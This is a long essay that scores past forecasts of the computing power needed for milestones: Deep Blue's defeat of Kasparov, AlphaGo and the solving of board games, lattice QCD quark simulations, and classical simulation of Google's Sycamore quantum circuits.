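The Deep Thought team's forecast is the most useful one in chess, because it gives a speed, a depth, a rating and a date. By 1990 three of the team had joined IBM to build a successor. Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions a second and played at about 2600 on the US rating scale. The new machine would use 1,000 copies of a chip Hsu was designing, each examining at least three million positions a second. Because the chips would duplicate some work and wait for one another, the team expected 1,000 of them to be at least 300 times as fast as one, which would give about a billion positions a second.

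The planned machine would search 1,333 times as fast as Deep Thought. Each extra ply requires six times the speed, so the machine could search four plies deeper. At 200 points per ply, that would add 800 points and raise the rating to 3400. Hsu and colleagues put this 500 points above Kasparov's record, so they must have rated him at about 2900 on the same scale. They thought speed alone would make the machine a serious challenger and that other planned improvements would let it win, "perhaps as soon as 1992".

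Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe the machine that IBM eventually built.

| | Forecast in 1990 | Deep Blue in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess chips | 1,000 | 480 |
| Positions per second, each chip | at least 3 million | 2 to 2.5 million |
| Positions per second, whole machine | 1 billion | 126 million on average |
| Search depth in most lines | 14 or 15 plies | 12.2 plies |
| Strength against Kasparov | 500 points higher | about level |

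The team had expected the new machine to play its first game in 1992, but the first chips arrived in September 1995 and needed a revision. In the meantime the team played with an interim machine, Deep Thought 2, which searched four to seven million positions a second. A first version of Deep Blue, which had 216 chips and searched 50 to 100 million positions a second, lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996. IBM won the 1997 match without reaching the forecast speed. Deep Blue typically searched 100 to 200 million positions a second in that match and never sustained more than 330 million.

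Searching in parallel wasted more of the chips' capacity than the team had allowed for. The 480 chips could in principle examine about a billion positions a second, as forecast, but the machine averaged an eighth of that. Supercomputers show a similar gap between peak and usable speed. Campbell and colleagues put the full machine's efficiency at 8 to 12%, against the 30% implied by the 1990 plan, and say that they did little work on the parallel search after 1996.

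The compute error is +0.9 orders of magnitude, measured against the planned speed of one billion positions per second. Needing less speed than planned would by itself have brought the win forward by about seven months. But the forecast assumed that speed would grow tenfold about every eight months, and between 1990 and 1997 tenfold growth took more than three years. This slower growth delayed the win by 5.6 years, so the forecast was five years too early overall.

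The estimate of a billion positions a second was for a 500-point lead over Kasparov. Deep Blue's lead was far smaller, so its win at a lower speed doesn't show that the estimate was too cautious. By the team's own rule, matching Kasparov required searching only 1.5 plies deeper than Deep Thought, or about 11 million positions a second. Deep Blue won narrowly at 126 million, more than ten times that speed, which gives a compute error of −1.1.

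The match scores support the second reading. At Deep Blue's actual speeds, the rule predicts a rating lead over Kasparov of about 210 points in 1996 and 270 in 1997. A player with those leads should score about 9.6 points in 12 games, but Deep Blue scored 5.5. Twelve games is a small sample. However, Deep Blue also had a far better evaluation function than Deep Thought, which should have raised its score above what the rule predicts from speed alone.

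Both compute errors are measured in positions instead of arithmetic operations. Deep Thought's evaluation had about 120 adjustable parameters, while Deep Blue's chips recognised roughly 8,000 features, so Deep Blue did more work per position. Counting operations would therefore make the second error more negative. But Deep Blue's speed is only an upper limit on what the task required, which could shift the error the other way. A few years later, Vladimir Kramnik, who succeeded Kasparov as champion, found that a commercial program on his laptop played better than Deep Blue.

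It is also debatable whether Deep Blue was the stronger player. After the match, Levy (1997) reviewed two decades of predictions to see how close they had come, and compared them with extrapolations from search speed and from yearly rating gains. He ranked Deep Blue among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand, and in his oral history he still thought Kasparov was slightly better. Most of the forecasters had been asked when a machine would win such a match, and Deep Blue did win. But for anyone who meant that a machine would be clearly superior, 1997 is too early a date, and the optimists were off by more years.

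### The objections and how they fared

Some people argued at the time that each extra ply would add less than the one before. Robinson (1995), in *Speculation*, extrapolated from Thompson's results and the Deep Thought of 1990, and allowed only 40 points per doubling of search speed above a rating of 2500. This is about half of what the 200-point rule implies, and it gives a machine searching 3.75 billion positions a second a rating of about 3000. At Deep Blue's actual speed, the same 40 points per doubling give a rating of about 2900, level with Kasparov. Part of that agreement must be luck, since the calculation leaves out everything the team did to improve the evaluation.

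Heinz later ran enough games to confirm the effect. He had the commercial program Fritz 6 play itself 14,650 times, with one side searching a ply deeper. Searching seven plies against six was worth 169 points, nine against eight was worth 118, and 12 against 11 was worth 84. Most of the decline came from extra draws, while the deeper side still lost about 11% of games. If Deep Thought had gained at these rates, and at 84 points for each ply beyond 12, four more plies would have added about 350 points instead of 800. The 1990 forecast would then have put the new machine about 50 points above Kasparov instead of 500. Fritz was a different program, and results from self-play may not carry over exactly to games against people, but the objection that each extra ply adds less clearly held. The gains have kept shrinking since. According to *The New Chess World Champion* (2014), people estimated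 that doubling the speed added 50 points in about 2004 and nearer 30 ten years later.

Hyatt objected that programs lacked chess knowledge. He had puzzled for two years over the isolated passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop and which has no friendly pawn on a neighboring file. Such a pawn wins some games and is a burden in others, and no program could search far enough ahead to tell which. Good general rules could also lead to bad moves. He described a program that gave so much weight to keeping a rook on the seventh rank that it left the rook there, with nothing to attack, until too late. Hyatt thought search was already deep enough, but that adding the necessary knowledge would take until 2010 or later.

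Hyatt was right that chess knowledge was missing. After the 1996 defeat, the Deep Blue team decided that its search was acceptable and spent most of the next 15 months on the evaluation function, adding features in response to mistakes in the Kasparov games and in practice against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. One change concerned rooks on a file blocked by a pawn that could soon leave the file by capturing, and Campbell and colleagues call it critically important in the second game of 1997. A 4–2 defeat corresponds to playing about 120 rating points below an opponent, and a 3.5–2.5 win to playing about 60 above. Extra speed accounts for only about 60 points of that 180-point swing, even at 200 points per ply. Six-game matches are too short to establish how much of the improvement came from knowledge, but the missing knowledge is a fair example of hidden complexity. Hyatt overestimated how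 long it would take to supply, since one well-funded team with grandmaster help added enough of it in little more than a year.

*Chess and Computers* records that when Kasparov was asked in 1989 whether a computer would ever be champion, he answered "Ridiculous!" He told the Deep Thought team that a computer searching a billion positions a second might beat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!", because the best players could study a machine's weaknesses and steer the game towards them. Levy had done this for years, using slow plans that paid off beyond the depth a program could search, and it worked for Kasparov in 1996.

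It failed in the second game of 1997, when Deep Blue outplayed Kasparov in a slow strategic position of the kind that programs had always handled badly. Kasparov resigned, although analysts later found that he could have forced a draw. According to Levy, a rare bug had just made the machine play a poor move, and Kasparov assumed that the machine would never have allowed a draw. The next three games were drawn. In the sixth, he played two standard opening moves in the wrong order, and Deep Blue instantly replied with a knight sacrifice from its stored opening moves.

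## Go and other board games: forecasts overtaken by new methods

After Deep Blue's win, people who doubted that fast search could do much outside chess pointed to Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They capture stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

### Why chess-style search failed

A Go player typically chooses among about 200 legal moves, compared with 35 to 38 in chess. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) calculated that, even with pruning, looking 14 plies ahead means examining about 60 billion positions in chess and ten thousand trillion (10^16) in Go. At 200 million positions a second, the chess search would take five minutes and the Go search a year and a half.

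Faster machines would eventually have closed that gap. To finish the Go search in three minutes, a computer would have to be about 260,000 times as fast as Deep Blue. If speed grew tenfold every five years, such a machine would arrive in about 2024.

Judging the positions at the end of the search was a harder problem. A chess program can get a fair idea of who is ahead by adding up the pieces. Hans Berliner told the newspaper that losing one pawn can decide almost any game between champions, whereas a Go player can lose a whole fight along one edge and still win elsewhere. Stones also have no fixed value. A group counts for its owner only if it is "alive", meaning that the opponent can't capture it, and whether it is alive may depend on one stone. A program therefore has to search ahead to find out which stones to count.

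Programmers tried to code this judgment by hand. David Fotland's program The Many Faces of Go, one of the strongest of the 1990s, recognised about 1,100 patterns of stones and considered only five or ten moves on a typical turn. Fotland called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go".

### Three forecasts of the date

In the same article, Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, said that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". He thought so because the programs were so weak that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat all of them after a few months.

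Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chips, took the opposite view ten years later. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he predicted that brute force would produce a champion-level machine within ten years. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading Go program Crazy Stone, was asked when a machine would beat a professional without a head start. He said maybe ten years, and added that he did not like to make predictions.

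AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast year | Date error (years, from 2016) | Computing power stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hut | 1997 | 2097 or later | +81 or more | none |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | 2007 | by 2017 | up to +1 | 100 trillion positions a second |
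| Coulom | 2014 | about 2024 | +8 | none |

Hut's remark was a guess in a newspaper interview, and people have probably repeated it so often because it was so far off. Coulom's error is more informative, since he knew the programs as well as anyone. He spoke during a lull in progress. According to Tsan-sheng Hsu's (2018) lecture slides, *Two-Player Perfect Information Games*, programs reached the first amateur master grade in 2010 and the third in 2011, and one beat a top-ranked professional with a four-stone head start in 2012, but no major breakthrough followed for several years. Other experts were also cautious. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016), which announced the win over Fan Hui, noted that experts had expected a win over an elite professional to take at least another ten years.

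### A million times Deep Blue

Feng-hsiung Hsu's forecast is the only one of the three with a calculation behind it. He wanted a Go machine to look 12 plies ahead, as Deep Blue had in chess, and he took Go to offer nearly ten times as many moves per turn. Even with the square-root saving from alpha-beta pruning, a tenfold difference in moves becomes a millionfold difference in work over 12 plies. (With 200 moves against 38, the difference is closer to 20,000-fold.)

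Hsu planned to remove this factor with null-move pruning. When one side is far ahead in a line of play, the program runs a shallow search as if that side had skipped its next turn. If that side is still far ahead, the program stops searching the line. Hsu estimated that repeated use of this trick reduces the growth per ply to about the fourth root of the number of moves. For 200 moves that is 3.8, compared with 6.2 for chess with alpha-beta pruning alone. A machine no faster than Deep Blue could then search 12 plies in Go, but it could not evaluate the positions it reached.

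Hsu needed the extra speed for that judgment. Working out whether one group of stones is alive can take a search of 1,000 to a million positions, and a board may have more than ten such groups affecting one another. If the sizes of these searches multiply, a single judgment could require searching a million to the tenth power, or 10^60, positions. Hsu proposed storing the result of each local fight with a map of the points it depended on, and reusing the result until one of those points changed. He thought this could conceivably keep the search for each judgment between 1,000 and a million positions.

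Hsu's hardware estimate multiplied three factors of 100. One chip made with the manufacturing process just entering production in 2007 could search 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue. Combining 480 of these chips would give at least another factor of 100, and the third would come from Moore's law over the next ten years. The resulting machine would be a million times as fast as Deep Blue and search more than 100 trillion positions a second, though Hsu's "gut feeling" was that one trillion would be enough.

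A critic argued in Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?* that Hsu had badly underestimated the computation needed to judge a position, because deciding which stones are alive is as hard as choosing a move. The critic also thought stored results would help less than Hsu hoped, since local fights are so entangled that tracking which results still hold would itself take a lot of time.

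This objection concerns the weakest part of the estimate. One judgment could require examining anywhere from a thousand to 10^60 positions, depending on how well the stored results worked, and no plausible growth in hardware could cover that range. Hsu was organising a student project to test the idea, but nobody built the full machine, so the dispute was never settled.

### Judging positions with random games

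In 2006, before Hsu wrote, Coulom had introduced a different approach to the problem called Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing random games from it and counting the wins. A decade after Deep Blue's victory, Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown* reported that a new algorithm could take on strong human players. Hsu doubted that Monte Carlo methods would play a significant part in beating the best players.

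Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) describe the method as a loop of four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves down its search tree until it reaches a position at the edge.
2. From there it plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. It adds the win or loss to the record of every position on the path.
4. It adds one new position to the tree and starts again.

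When time runs out, the program normally plays the move with the most wins. A move that won 65,000 of 100,000 random games is safer than one that won 7 of 10, even though its winning percentage is lower.

The method needs no rule for judging an unfinished position, because the random games run to the end, where the winner is easy to determine. It handles the number of legal moves by playing most of its games from moves that have done well so far, and some from moves it has rarely tried. In August 2009 the program Fuego used it to beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, on a small board of 9 by 9 lines. Schaeffer and colleagues still rated the best programs of 2014 as strong amateurs on the full board.

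### AlphaGo's two networks

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks. The policy network predicts which moves a strong player would consider, so the search can skip most of the others. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search doesn't have to continue to the end of the game. Chess-style search had failed at Go because there were too many possible moves and no quick way to judge a position, and the two networks addressed both problems.

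DeepMind first trained the policy network on 30 million moves from games between human experts, until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with the previous record of 44%. The network then improved by playing thousands of games against versions of itself, and DeepMind used the improved networks to train the value network. According to Silver and Hassabis, the policy network could beat the best earlier programs without any search. On a single machine, the full system lost one of 500 games against them.

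The computing power AlphaGo needed for play then fell quickly. NVIDIA's *Doing More with More* lists the chips and their power rating for three versions. The chips are GPUs, which are graphics chips, and TPUs, which Google designed for neural networks.

| Version | Year | Chips used in play | Power rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | 2015 | 176 GPUs | 40 kilowatts |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | 2016 | 48 TPUs | 10 kilowatts |
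| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 4 TPUs | 1 kilowatt |

Power use fell by a factor of 40 in about two years while the program became stronger. Some of the drop came from better chips rather than better algorithms.

Training took far more computation than play. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, by playing 29 million games against itself over 40 days, and it was beating AlphaGo Lee after three days. It ran 1,600 simulations per move, or roughly nine trillion in total at 200 moves a game. The 64 GPUs that NVIDIA lists for training are far too few to have generated all those games as well as updating the network. Its successor AlphaZero also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports superhuman play within 24 hours. The amount of computation was still large, because training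 of this kind used thousands of TPUs.

### How to score Hsu's forecast

Hsu estimated the speed of a machine that would play at champion level, so his forecast should be compared with the computing power AlphaGo used in play. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) estimates that AlphaGo used about 75 times as many processors as Deep Blue, on chips about 100 times better, which made it about 7,500 times as powerful. Hsu's estimate was a million times, a compute error of +2.1. His gut feeling of a trillion positions a second, or 5,000 to 10,000 times Deep Blue's speed, was very close to that 7,500 figure.

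That agreement is partly due to luck. Thompson and his co-authors had to assume how many processors AlphaGo used, and processor counts are a poor way to compare a machine that has chess chips with one that has 48 TPUs. The compute error could easily be off by an order of magnitude.

Counting positions gives a very different result. Silver and Hassabis write that Deep Blue searched thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo, so Hsu's machine would have searched at least a billion times more than AlphaGo, a compute error of +9 or above. In about a tenth of a second, it would have searched as many positions as AlphaGo Zero did in its entire training. But a neural network does far more arithmetic on each position than a chess chip does, so this score greatly exaggerates how much less computing AlphaGo needed.

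The forecast needs separate entries for its date, target and method. The date was right, whether one counts the match against Lee or AlphaGo's 3–0 win over the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017. The compute error is about +2 for champion-level play by any method, and a shortcut caused it. Champion-level play by brute force has no score because nobody tried it.

The correct date is weak evidence that Hsu's calculation was sound. If a method works, the computing power it needs is an upper limit on what the goal requires, and a shortcut can only bring the date forward. Hsu's estimate would have been an upper limit if brute force could have reached champion level on the machine he described. If the critic was right about how much computing it takes to judge positions, Hsu got the date right from a flawed calculation.

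### Forecasts of when games would be solved

Solving a game means proving what happens when both sides play perfectly, a much stricter standard than beating a champion. A game is weakly solved when someone has found a strategy that secures this result from the starting position, and strongly solved when the best play is known from every legal position. For some games, we can prove who wins but don't know a winning strategy. In Hex, for example, John Nash proved around 1950 that the first player can always win, without showing how.

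At a London tournament for game programs in August 1990, Allis, van den Herik and Herschberg predicted how strong programs would be in 2000. They published the predictions as a table in *Which games will survive?* (1991). Van den Herik and two other colleagues made a similar table for 2010 in the survey *Games Solved: Now and in the Future* (2002). Tsan-sheng Hsu reproduces both tables, which use five levels: amateur, grandmaster (beating most people), world champion, above champion and solved. Neither table gives an amount of computing power, so only the dates can be scored.

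| Game | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Men's Morris | solved by 2000 | solved in 1995 | met |
| Go-Moku (five in a row) | solved by 2000 | solved in 1995 | met |
| Awari | solved by 2000 | solved in 2002 | two years late |
| Renju (a stricter Go-Moku) | above champion by 2000 | solved in 2000 | exceeded |
| Chess | world champion by 2000 | beat Kasparov in 1997 | met |
| Othello | above champion by 2000 | beat the champion 6–0 in 1997 | met |
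| Go, 9 by 9 | grandmaster by 2000 | beat a top player in 2009 | late |
| Checkers | solved by 2010 | solved in 2007 | met |
| Othello | solved by 2010 | solved in 2023 | 13 years late |
| Go, 9 by 9 | world champion by 2010 | beat a top player in 2009 | roughly met |
| Go, 19 by 19 | amateur by 2010 | first amateur master grade in 2010 | met |

The 1990 list of games to be solved by 2000 also had Connect Four and Qubic, a three-dimensional form of tic-tac-toe. Neither was much of a forecast, because both had already been solved. University of Alberta's *Solved Games* dates the solution of Connect Four to 1988, and Oren Patashnik had solved Qubic in 1980. Leaving them out lowers the score for that column from four out of five to two out of three. Even so, most of these forecasts were good, and the misses were too optimistic. For full-board Go, by contrast, AlphaGo came earlier than most people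 expected. However, the tables looked only ten years ahead, and the people who made them worked on these games themselves.

John Romein and Henri Bal solved awari, a game of sowing and capturing stones, by using 144 processors to work backwards from the end of the game through all 889 billion positions (Müller, 2023, *Solution Methods for Two Player Games*). Methods that list every position have kept pace with hardware. Tsan-sheng Hsu puts their limit in 1994 at about 10^11 positions. Twenty years later, Geoffrey Irving used a Cray supercomputer to solve pentago, which has 3 × 10^15 positions. That is a tenfold gain every 4.5 years, almost the same as the average growth of the fastest supercomputers since 1993.

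On that trend, nobody could have listed the roughly 10^20 positions of checkers until about 2034, or the 10^28 of Othello until about 2070. Both games were weakly solved decades earlier, because a weak solution requires examining only a small part of a game's positions. To prove that a player can secure a draw, a program has to find only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves, and it can ignore positions that those replies avoid.

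After Jonathan Schaeffer's checkers program Chinook lost a title match to the champion Marion Tinsley, Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues argued in *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* (1993) that additional search eventually stops being worth the computation, and that checkers was close to that point. Chinook took the title in 1994, and in 2007 Schaeffer's team proved that checkers is a draw. They stored the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the opening until the lines of play reached that database.

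In 2023, Hiroki Takizawa proved that Othello is a draw. He used a strong program to estimate the result of every position with 50 empty squares, and chose 2,587 that would be enough to prove a draw if their estimates were confirmed. Searching from these produced about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, which a specialised program solved on three supercomputers. Müller puts the total number of positions searched at 10^18, ten orders of magnitude fewer than the game contains. The forecasters had expected checkers and Othello to be solved in the same decade, although Othello has about 100 million times as many positions.

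Neural networks have helped much less with solving games than with playing them. A player can ignore moves that look bad, but a proof has to show that every move by the losing side fails, including those no sensible person would make. There are so many of these moves that the time a network takes to judge each position becomes a serious problem. By November 2023, the largest square Go board anyone had fully solved was 5 by 5, and Müller listed 6 by 6 as a near-term challenge. Tsan-sheng Hsu's slides nevertheless mark 19-by-19 Go as "solved" because of AlphaGo's matches. This is target drift, since those matches showed that a program could beat the best human players, but nobody knows the result of perfect play on the full board.

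## Quarks and quantum circuits: the same calculation with fewer operations

Two problems in physics allow a test of forecasts without target drift, because researchers kept the target fixed while they cut the number of operations needed to reach it. One is computing the masses of particles made of quarks, and the other is simulating a quantum computer on an ordinary one. Physicists already knew the equations in both cases, so a forecast could be wrong only about the computing power needed to solve them.

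### Quarks on a grid

Quantum chromodynamics (QCD) is the theory of the strong force, which binds quarks into protons, neutrons and other particles. Nobody can solve its equations by hand for a particle such as the proton, so lattice QCD replaces space and time with a four-dimensional grid. Quarks sit on the grid points, and the gluon field, which carries the force, sits on the links between neighbouring points. A program generates many random snapshots of the gluon field, called configurations, with probabilities set by the theory, and averages over them to get a particle's mass. Physicists then repeat the calculation on finer grids and extrapolate to zero spacing.

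The effect of quarks on the gluon field takes the most computation to simulate. Pairs of quarks and antiquarks constantly appear and vanish, and to account for them a program must solve an enormous system of linear equations at every step. Giusti notes in *Light dynamical fermions on the lattice* (2006) that computers were too slow for this for more than twenty years. Physicists had to leave the effect out, which caused an error that nobody could estimate reliably.

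Jansen (2008), in *Lattice QCD*, recalls a forecast from a 1989 conference on Capri that useful contact with experiments would require both a 10^8-fold increase in computing power and "spectacular algorithmic advances". The computing power available then was 10 to 100 gigaflops, so the increase meant reaching at least an exaflop.

### The Berlin Wall

In 2001, at the field's annual conference in Berlin, Akira Ukawa presented a formula for the cost of simulations with two kinds of light quark. Farchioni, Gebert and colleagues (2002), in *Numerical simulation tests with light dynamical quarks*, give it in this form:

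operations = 5.9 × 10^6 × (mπ ÷ mρ)^−6 × (L ÷ a)^5 × (r0 ÷ a)^2

The result is the number of FLOP for roughly one independent configuration. L is the width of the simulated box, a is the grid spacing, and r0 is a reference length of about 0.5 femtometres (1 fm = 10^−15 metres). mπ and mρ are the masses of the pion and the rho meson, two particles that each consist of a quark and an antiquark. The square of the pion's mass is proportional to the mass of its quarks, so the sixth power means that halving the quark mass multiplies the number of FLOP by about eight.

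In nature the ratio of the two masses is about 0.18, but simulating ratios below 0.5 was difficult in 2001. Lowering the ratio from 0.5 to 0.18 on the same grid multiplies the computation required by about 460. Halving the grid spacing in a box of the same width multiplies it by 128, although the number of grid points grows only 16-fold.

Lighter quarks required more operations for three reasons. The solver needed more iterations to solve the linear equations. The forces on the gluon field became more erratic, so the program had to move the field in shorter steps. Successive configurations also resembled each other for longer, so the program needed more steps to produce an independent one. If each effect grows in inverse proportion to the quark mass, the number of operations grows in inverse proportion to the cube of the mass, as in the formula.

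*SuperB*, a 2007 design report for a particle collider, says physicists named this steep rise the "Berlin wall" after the city that hosted the conference. Farchioni and colleagues thought simulations would have to use quarks heavier than real ones "in the foreseeable future". *Actions for dynamical fermion simulations*, a 2003 review, predicted that simulating light quarks would take even more computing power than the formula implied.

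These extrapolations relied on a narrow range of fairly heavy quarks. A competing analysis, *Cost of QCD simulations with n_f=2 dynamical Wilson fermions*, found that the computing needed rose as the inverse pion mass to the power 2.8 in one set of runs and 4.3 in another, compared with Ukawa's 6. The wall was also specific to Wilson fermions, one way of putting quarks on a grid. Giusti notes that simulations with another formulation, staggered fermions, were already much faster in 2001 and included much lighter quarks, but the formulation's theoretical basis was in doubt.

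### How the wall came down

The standard algorithm, hybrid Monte Carlo, treats the gluon field like a mechanical system. The program gives the field a random push, follows its motion in many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the result. Calculating the force from the quarks at each step takes most of the computing time.

Martin Hasenbusch split that force into one part from an artificially heavy quark and another that corrects for the difference between the heavy quark and the light one. The heavy quark's force is strong, but its equations are easy to solve. The correction takes a lot of computation, but it is weak, so the program can update it much less often. *Algorithms for Dynamical Fermions* describes tests with two or three such parts, each with its own step length, chosen so that force times step length stayed roughly constant. According to *HMC algorithm with multiple time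 scale integration and mass preconditioning*, this method made simulations at a mass ratio of about 0.3 feasible on a grid with a spacing of 0.08 fm.

Martin Lüscher split the force by location instead, a method called domain decomposition. He divided the grid into blocks, so that a processor could compute the forces inside its own block without waiting for data from the others. The weaker forces between blocks involve the whole grid, and the program computes them less often. *Algorithms for Dynamical Fermions* rates the two methods as comparable in speed, probably because both split the force into parts. Giusti compared a formula for the number of operations Lüscher's algorithm needs with Ukawa's formula. The number was now inversely proportional to the quark mass rather than to its cube, and the constant in front was about 100 times smaller.

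Deflation reduces the number of iterations the solver needs. Without it, most iterations come from a few slowly converging patterns in the solution, which belong to the smallest eigenvalues of the equations. Deflation builds an approximate description of these patterns and handles them separately. With deflation, Jansen found that the computation required barely rose until the quark mass fell below 5 megaelectronvolts (MeV), close to the real average of about 3.5 MeV for the two lightest quarks. This result came from a curve fitted to measurements at 20 MeV and above.

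Multigrid solvers extend the idea with a series of increasingly coarse grids. An error that varies slowly across a fine grid varies quickly across a coarse one, where a solver can remove it with few operations. The program then carries the correction back to the fine grid. None of these four methods changes the equations or the answer.

### Scoring the lattice forecasts

Physicists usually compared the computing needed for 1,000 independent configurations. On a grid of 24 × 24 × 24 × 40 points with a spacing of 0.08 fm, Ukawa's formula gives roughly 1,500 teraflop-years at real quark masses. A teraflop-year is about 3 × 10^19 operations, the work of a machine that sustains one teraflop for a year. *Twisted mass lattice QCD*, which drew on measured computing requirements for the new algorithms, estimated about one teraflop-year for the same job, so the compute error is about +3.2. For a box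 3 fm wide with a spacing of 0.1 fm, Giusti's formula gives 1.7 teraflop-years and Ukawa's gives 3,300, an error of +3.3.

Both later figures are extrapolations from heavier quarks, so they need checking against real runs. In 2008 Stephan Dürr and colleagues computed the masses of the proton and other common particles in *Ab-initio Determination of Light Hadron Masses*, and the results agreed with experiment. Jansen reports that they used pion masses of about 200 to 500 MeV and extrapolated to the real value of about 140 MeV. He considered the calculation a first benchmark that another group should repeat with a different grid formulation.

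Two years later, *Lattice QCD at the physical point* (2010) reported simulations with quark masses down to and below their real values, in boxes up to 6 fm wide. By Ukawa's formula, 1,000 configurations in a 6 fm box with real quark masses and a spacing of 0.1 fm would take about 100,000 teraflop-years, or 40 years on the fastest computer of 2010 running at full speed.

The 1989 forecast, which assumed spectacular algorithms as well as an exaflop machine, was too high by a similar margin. Jansen wrote in 2008 that fully realistic simulations were possible on machines of a few hundred teraflops, which gives a compute error of about +4 in machine speed. The first exaflop machine arrived 14 years after Dürr's result.

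Jansen also credits faster computers and better ways of representing quarks on the grid, but he considers algorithms the major factor. At the average rate supercomputers have sped up since 1993, hardware alone would have taken about 14 years to provide the 3.2 orders of magnitude.

### Imitating a quantum chip

A quantum computer works with qubits. An ordinary computer generally needs 2^n complex numbers, called amplitudes, to describe the state of n qubits exactly. For 53 qubits, that is about 9 × 10^15 amplitudes. In 2019 Google ran random circuits on a 53-qubit chip called Sycamore. Each circuit had 20 cycles of operations, called gates, many of them chosen at random. Measuring the qubits at the end gives a string of 53 zeros and ones, and some strings are more likely than others. The task was to produce a million strings with the right probabilities, and Sycamore did it in 200 seconds.

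The chip made many errors. Google tested it with the linear cross-entropy benchmark, on which perfect sampling scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. Sycamore scored about 0.002, roughly as if one string in 500 came from the right distribution and the rest were random.

*Quantum Advantage* (Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google made its estimate for an ordinary supercomputer. For circuits of up to 43 qubits, the team held every amplitude in memory, which took 250 terabytes for the largest. For bigger circuits, it split the circuit in half, simulated each half, and summed over all the ways the gates across the cut could act. The number of ways grows exponentially with the number of cycles. Google ran parts of this calculation and extrapolated to 10,000 years. That figure already included a reduction of about a thousandfold, because the simulation had to match only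 the chip's low accuracy.

IBM, which also builds quantum computers, replied within days. *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits* (Pednault, Gunnels and colleagues, 2019) proposed storing all the amplitudes on disk. At eight bytes each, they fill 64 pebibytes (a pebibyte is 2^50 bytes), and the Summit supercomputer had 250 pebibytes of disk space. The program would read the state into memory one slice at a time, apply every gate that affects only qubits within the slice, and write the slice back to disk. It would then slice the state along different qubits and repeat. Five full passes to or from disk would be enough to simulate 20 cycles.

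IBM estimated that the calculation would take 2.55 days, about three quarters of it spent moving data to and from disk. The time grew in proportion to the number of cycles, but each extra qubit doubled the storage needed, so 55 qubits would have overflowed Summit's disks. IBM never ran the calculation. Its plan would have computed every amplitude with high accuracy, which is far more than the task required.

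### From days to seconds

The methods that eventually beat Sycamore used tensor networks. A tensor is a table of numbers with several indices. Each gate in the circuit becomes a small tensor, and each line between two gates becomes an index that their tensors share. To contract two tensors, a program multiplies matching entries and sums over the shared index, which leaves one tensor, often a larger one. Contracting the whole network gives the amplitude of a chosen string.

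The order of the contractions doesn't affect the answer, but a bad order can require vastly more computation because it produces huge intermediate tables. Kshetrimayum and colleagues describe a method that searched for good orders automatically and cut the estimate for Summit to 195 days. If a table still doesn't fit in memory, the program can run the calculation with one index fixed at 0, run it again with that index fixed at 1, and add the results. This technique, called slicing, saves memory and produces many independent jobs that can run side by side.

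In *Simulating the Sycamore quantum supremacy circuits* (2021), Pan and Zhang used 60 GPUs for five days to generate a million strings with a benchmark score of 0.739, far above Sycamore's. But their strings were correlated, which made the task easier than generating independent strings, as Sycamore did.

Later that year Pan, Chen and Zhang (2021), in *Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits*, produced about a million independent strings in 15 hours on 512 GPUs. They matched the chip's low accuracy by deliberately cutting connections in the network. Each cut removes half of the terms in the sum, which reduces the computation needed for the contraction and halves the fidelity, a measure of how close the computed state is to the correct one. Eight cuts reduce the fidelity to 1/256, or 0.0039. Further approximations brought it to 0.0037, still higher than Sycamore's.

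In *Leapfrogging Sycamore*, Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used 1,432 GPUs to generate three million strings in 86.4 seconds, compared with the 600 seconds Sycamore took. They divided the network into 2^24 slices and contracted only 0.03% of them. They computed approximate probabilities for about three billion strings, in groups of 1,024, and kept the three million most likely. This selection raises the benchmark score about sevenfold without making the underlying simulation more accurate.

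| Date | Method | Hardware | Time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Google: two halves, sum over connections | Summit | 10,000 years | estimate |
| 2019 | IBM: all amplitudes on disk | Summit | 2.55 days | estimate |
| 2020 | Better contraction order | Summit | 195 days | estimate |
| March 2021 | Pan and Zhang: tensor network | 60 GPUs | 5 days | run, correlated strings |
| November 2021 | Pan and colleagues: network with cuts | 512 GPUs | 15 hours | run |
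| June 2024 | Zhao and colleagues: 0.03% of slices, then selection | 1,432 GPUs | 86.4 seconds | run, three million strings |

Kshetrimayum and colleagues call the 2024 result the first strong refutation of Google's claim. The selection step makes the result somewhat weaker than it looks. Without that step, Zhao and colleagues would have had to contract about seven times as many slices, which would have taken ten minutes on the same GPUs. That is almost exactly Sycamore's time, so the classical computer had still caught up with the chip in speed. Their actual run used 13.7 kilowatt-hours of electricity, against 4.3 for cooling Sycamore.

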